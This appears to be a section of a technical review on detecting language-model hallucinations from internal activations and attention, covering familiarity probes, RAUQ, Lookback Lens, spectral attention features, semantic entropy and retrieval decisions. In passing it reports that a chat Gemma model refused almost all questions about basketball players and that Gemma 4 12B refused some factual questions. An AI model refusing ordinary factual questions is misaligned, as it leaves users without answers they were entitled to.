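Models could recognise a famous athlete without being able to describe them correctly. The study sampled five one-sentence answers about each of the 42 well-known athletes and had another language model grade them. Under a strict standard, the four Bielik models, from smallest to largest, gave five correct answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under a more lenient standard that forgave omissions and unfinished sentences, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Almost all the famous names could be identified from the smallest model's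 activations, yet that model often invented achievements in its answers.

Dispersion helped little in finding those errors. Among the well-known athletes, the IPR in the 11B model separated the 33 with consistently correct answers from the other nine with an AUROC of 0.68. The model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer did slightly better, at 0.70. A classifier trained on the model's internal vector reached 0.93, but similar classifiers did no better than chance in several other comparisons, and nine athletes are too few for a firm conclusion.

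The study reports that semantic entropy did better at predicting correctness. This method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. In the 11B model, its AUROC for correctness was 0.87. However, this test included the 84 obscure and invented athletes, while the test of dispersion covered only the well-known ones. Assume that no answers about the obscure and invented athletes counted as correct. A detector that separated them perfectly from the famous athletes, and guessed at random among the famous ones, would then have scored

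$$\frac{84 \times 1 + 23 \times 0.5}{107} \approx 0.89$$

because the 107 athletes with errors include 84 unfamiliar and 23 famous ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy is better at finding errors about famous people.

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia readership, and 240 invented ones. Bielik 11B answered 6% of questions correctly about the least-read real entities and 68% about the most-read. A probe trained to tell real from invented names also predicted which real entities the model would mostly get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. Semantic entropy reached 0.81, but the difference could be due to chance. So a familiarity signal can predict errors when some entities are famous and others obscure, but predicts them poorly when all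 are famous. Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit for attention, which missed most errors that depended strongly on the entity.

Brzezinka found that the probe's scores still helped to predict errors in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after controlling for the entity's type and its popularity, measured by Wikipedia readership. This supports using internal signals rather than popularity figures alone. But the scores' average correlation with popularity was 0.28 to 0.57 in models with extra training on Polish text, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Dispersion did much worse on this broader set, separating real from invented names with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.75, presumably because many of the real entities were almost as unfamiliar to the models as the invented ones.

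### A signal read after the question

KEEN uses the vector at the name, before the model has processed any question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of uncertainty that could also depend on the question. They took the residual stream at one of the tokens that mark the end of the question and searched for latents that differed between right and wrong answers. A token in that position can collect information from the whole question.

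For each latent, they compared its average activation $\mu$ before correct answers and errors, using the statistic

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/n_{\text{error}}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations and $n$ the number of answers. A large difference counts for less if the activations vary a lot. As with the recognition latents, they chose the one with the best result on its worst kind of entity. They left out basketball players because the model, a chat version of Gemma 2B, refused almost all those questions, and they dropped its refusals about films, cities and songs.

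The selected latent predicted errors on new questions with an AUROC of 0.732. SAT Probe scored higher on most kinds of fact, but it used a separate probe for each kind and was tested on different models and questions, so the results don't show which signal is better. In ordinary text, the latent was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "His condition was not disclosed". This suggests that it represents missing information in general, whether the gap is in the model's knowledge or in a news report.

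Asking the model whether it knows an entity is a poor substitute for measuring its attention to the entity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. However, adding the unknown-entity direction made it less likely to answer "Yes" about known entities, so the recognition signal has some influence on these answers.

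### Attention detectors that don't need the entity marked

Marking the entity is easy when every prompt has the form "The player was born in". Real questions might describe the entity instead of naming it, use a pronoun for something in an earlier message, or name several entities, and some questions have no clear entity. Several detectors avoid this problem by measuring attention in other parts of the text.

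*Lookback Lens* (2024) measures how much the model attends to the prompt compared with the answer it has written so far. As *LEMON* (2026) describes the method, it takes the average attention weight per prompt token, $\bar{A}_p$, and per earlier answer token, $\bar{A}_r$, for every head and every new token. The ratio is

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

and a linear classifier uses the ratios from all the heads to find errors. Training it takes about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples.

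The ratio depends on the length of the prompt because it uses averages. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a prompt of 1,000 tokens and ten earlier tokens of the answer. The average weights are 0.0005 and 0.05, and the ratio is about 0.01. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the same division gives about 0.09. The prompt also includes the first token of the text, so a head that puts most of its weight on this attention sink can appear to use the prompt's content. A name is only a small part of most prompts, so the model could give it almost no attention without changing the ratio much.

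*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) uses only the attention from each answer token to the one just before it. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model wrote "falcon", but the right answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where its attention weight dropped sharply. Averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid the difference between right and wrong answers, as it can for attention to names.

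Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then calculates a confidence $c_i$ for each answer token:

$$c_1 = s_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's confidence in token $i$ (its probability, in the basic version), $a_{i,i-1}$ is the chosen head's attention to the previous token, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Uncertainty about one token therefore carries over to the next. The method averages the logarithms of the resulting values over the answer and takes its final score from the most uncertain of the middle layers. It needs no labelled answers.

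The attention term has a large effect in base models, where Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. If the head's attention to the previous token is 0.6, the second token's confidence is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.8$, or about 0.54. If the attention is 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.22. In instruction-tuned models, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and the same drop in attention lowers the confidence by only about 5%. A single-token answer, such as a year in some models, has no earlier answer token, so its score depends only on $s_1$.

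The group measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. Rejecting answers at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B. The first three rows are methods based on attention alone, an older one called Attention Score and two modified versions of it. The last row is the full RAUQ method.

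| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | CoQA | XSum | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Only answer tokens | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Only answer tokens, selected heads | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| RAUQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Selecting the heads helps, but most of the improvement comes from the last step, which adds the model's confidence in each token and carries it forward to the next token. Removing the attention weights from the full method often made it much worse. RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, compared with 450% for semantic entropy. RAUQ did slightly worse than trained detectors on the kind of data they were trained on and much better on other data. Most of the errors it failed to flag were common misconceptions, which again suggests that these methods work poorly when a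 model has learned a strong but wrong association.

A third approach uses the whole attention matrix of each head, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token that receives attention. Because tokens never attend to later ones, every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries. Attention Score therefore depends only on how strongly each token attends to itself. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) first converts the matrix into a Laplacian, a standard way to describe how the parts of a network connect. Its eigenvalues are

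$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii}$$

where $s_i$ now measures how much attention token $i$ receives and $a_{ii}$ is the attention it gives itself. A classifier gets the largest eigenvalues from every head. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which also uses these features, keeps either 10 or 100 per head. With 10, Llama-3.1 8B has 10,240 features for each answer.

The original study compared right and wrong answers from three models. The Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between the two in more heads than the older score did. But the study took ten eigenvalues per head and counted each as a separate example, while the older score gives one value per head. More examples make a small difference easier to detect, so the comparison favours the eigenvalues.

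The largest eigenvalues come from the tokens that receive the most attention, which usually include the sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out this connection and builds a detector, SinkProbe, directly on the sink scores $s_i$. These scores could indirectly measure attention to names. If the extraction heads shift attention from an unfamiliar name to the sink, the sink's score rises, and a classifier can use the change without being given the name's position. But the sink also gains attention when a head has no function in the current prompt, so the signal is less specific than attention to the entity.

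All the trained detectors need new labelled answers for each new model, because a coefficient for head 5 in layer 18 of one model is meaningless in another. *LEMON* is designed to remove this requirement by learning from attention maps in a way that carries over to language models it was not trained on.

### Facts in the model and facts in the prompt

A detector may target a different kind of error. *Lookback Lens* looks for contextual hallucinations, in which the model departs from a text in the prompt. If a user supplies a player's biography and asks for his birth year, the model only has to read the year from the prompt. Low attention to the biography is fairly direct evidence that the answer came from somewhere else. Without the biography, the year has to come from the model's parameters, and high attention to the prompt can't supply it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes a related distinction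 between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add claims the source doesn't support.

The same attention weight can therefore require different remedies. If a model ignores a document that contains the answer, a system can have the model try again. *Lookback Lens* does this by generating eight candidates for the next piece of text and keeping the one its classifier rates highest. This works only if at least one candidate is right, which is less likely when the fact is in neither the model nor the prompt.

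Work on entity tracking also concerns information in the prompt. In *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, Jeon and Strube (2025) studied how models follow the people and things mentioned in a text. They counted every noun phrase of up to four words as an entity, including "it". They averaged attention over all heads in the last layer and divided the total into the shares between entity tokens and other tokens, among entity tokens, and among other tokens. They studied five models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, using film reviews and essays by learners of English.

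These shares depend partly on how many entity tokens a text contains. In one of Jeon and Strube's examples, 6 of the 11 tokens belong to entities. If all pairs of tokens had the same attention, the 30 of 55 pairs that connect an entity token with a non-entity token would have 55% of the total. A large share therefore does not necessarily mean that the model favours entities. Comparing attention on the same texts before and after training avoids this problem. Jeon and Strube found that fine-tuning on film reviews made the models better at rating them and increased their attention to entity tokens. They interpret the extra attention as the reason for the better ratings, but they did not block or change it to see whether the ratings would get worse.

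This result differs from the findings on factual recall, although both link attention to entities with better answers. In a film review, the words around a name usually express the opinion, so the model can rate the review without having stored anything about the film. The study also averages attention over the heads of the last layer, while facts in Llama-like models move to the final position mainly in the middle layers and through a few heads.

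### Deciding when to look something up

These signals can be used to decide when a system should search for documents instead of relying on the model's memory. A signal is most useful for this if it is available before the model answers. The table compares the detectors by when they produce a score and what they need.

| Signal | What it uses | When it is ready | Labels needed | What it predicts |
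|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Probe | Attention from the final position to marked entity tokens | Before the answer | Right and wrong answers | Whether this answer is right |
| KEEN | Vectors at the entity's last token | Before the question | Accuracy on several questions per entity | Average accuracy on the entity |
| Activation dispersion | MLP activations at the final position | Before the answer | Some familiar and unfamiliar names, to choose a layer | Whether the entity is familiar |
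| Uncertainty direction | One latent after the question | Before the answer | Right and wrong answers | Whether this answer is right |
| Lookback Lens | Attention to the prompt and the answer so far | During the answer | Passages with and without errors | Departures from a given text |
| RAUQ | Attention to the previous answer token, and token confidence | After the answer | None | Quality of the answer |
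| Spectral features | Attention that each token receives in every head | After the answer | Right and wrong answers | Whether this answer is right |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | After several answers | None | Whether answers agree |

Gottesman and Geva suggest using KEEN to decide when to retrieve documents, and Brzezinka proposes the same for familiarity probes. Neither study retrieved any documents, so they don't show how much retrieval would improve the answers. Brzezinka tested how well different signals rank answers by their risk of being wrong. The system answers the questions with the lowest estimated risk first, and the score is its error rate averaged over every possible stopping point, so lower is better. Across four models, semantic entropy did better than the familiarity probe, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.80.

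Most of that gap comes from Gemma 4 12B, the only one of the four models that refused to answer some questions. The grader usually counted its refusals as correct, which penalises a probe that ranks unfamiliar entities as risky. Across the other three models, semantic entropy averages 0.82 and the probe averages 0.83, compared with an error rate of 0.91 if the system answers everything. The probe needs one run of the model and no generated answer, while semantic entropy needs five answers and another model to group them.

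The benefit of retrieval depends on how often the model would have been right without it. Suppose a search leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, whatever the question. Llama-2 7B answers 18% of questions about players' birth years correctly, but only 5% in the fifth of questions with the lowest SAT Probe scores. Searching for that fifth would raise overall accuracy from 18% to about 33%. Searching for every player would raise it to 80%, so the attention signal would be useful mainly for reducing the number of searches.

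Llama-2 70B names the right director for 86% of films, but for only 66% of the lowest-scoring fifth. Searching for just the films in that fifth would raise accuracy to about 89%, while searching for every film would lower it to 80%. Using the signal to choose when to search would therefore improve accuracy here as well as save searches, because the model is less reliable than the search on low-scoring films.

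To apply this rule to a single question, a system has to compare the model's chance of being right with the search's, and a ranking alone doesn't provide the model's chance. Brzezinka's probe estimated the chance that an entity was real. Used as estimates of the chance of a correct answer, its scores were off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average. Adjusting them with labelled answers reduced this gap to at most about 6 points. But the models were wrong so often that predicting the same chance of error for every question would also have produced a small gap, so this result is little evidence that the probe could choose the right questions to look up.
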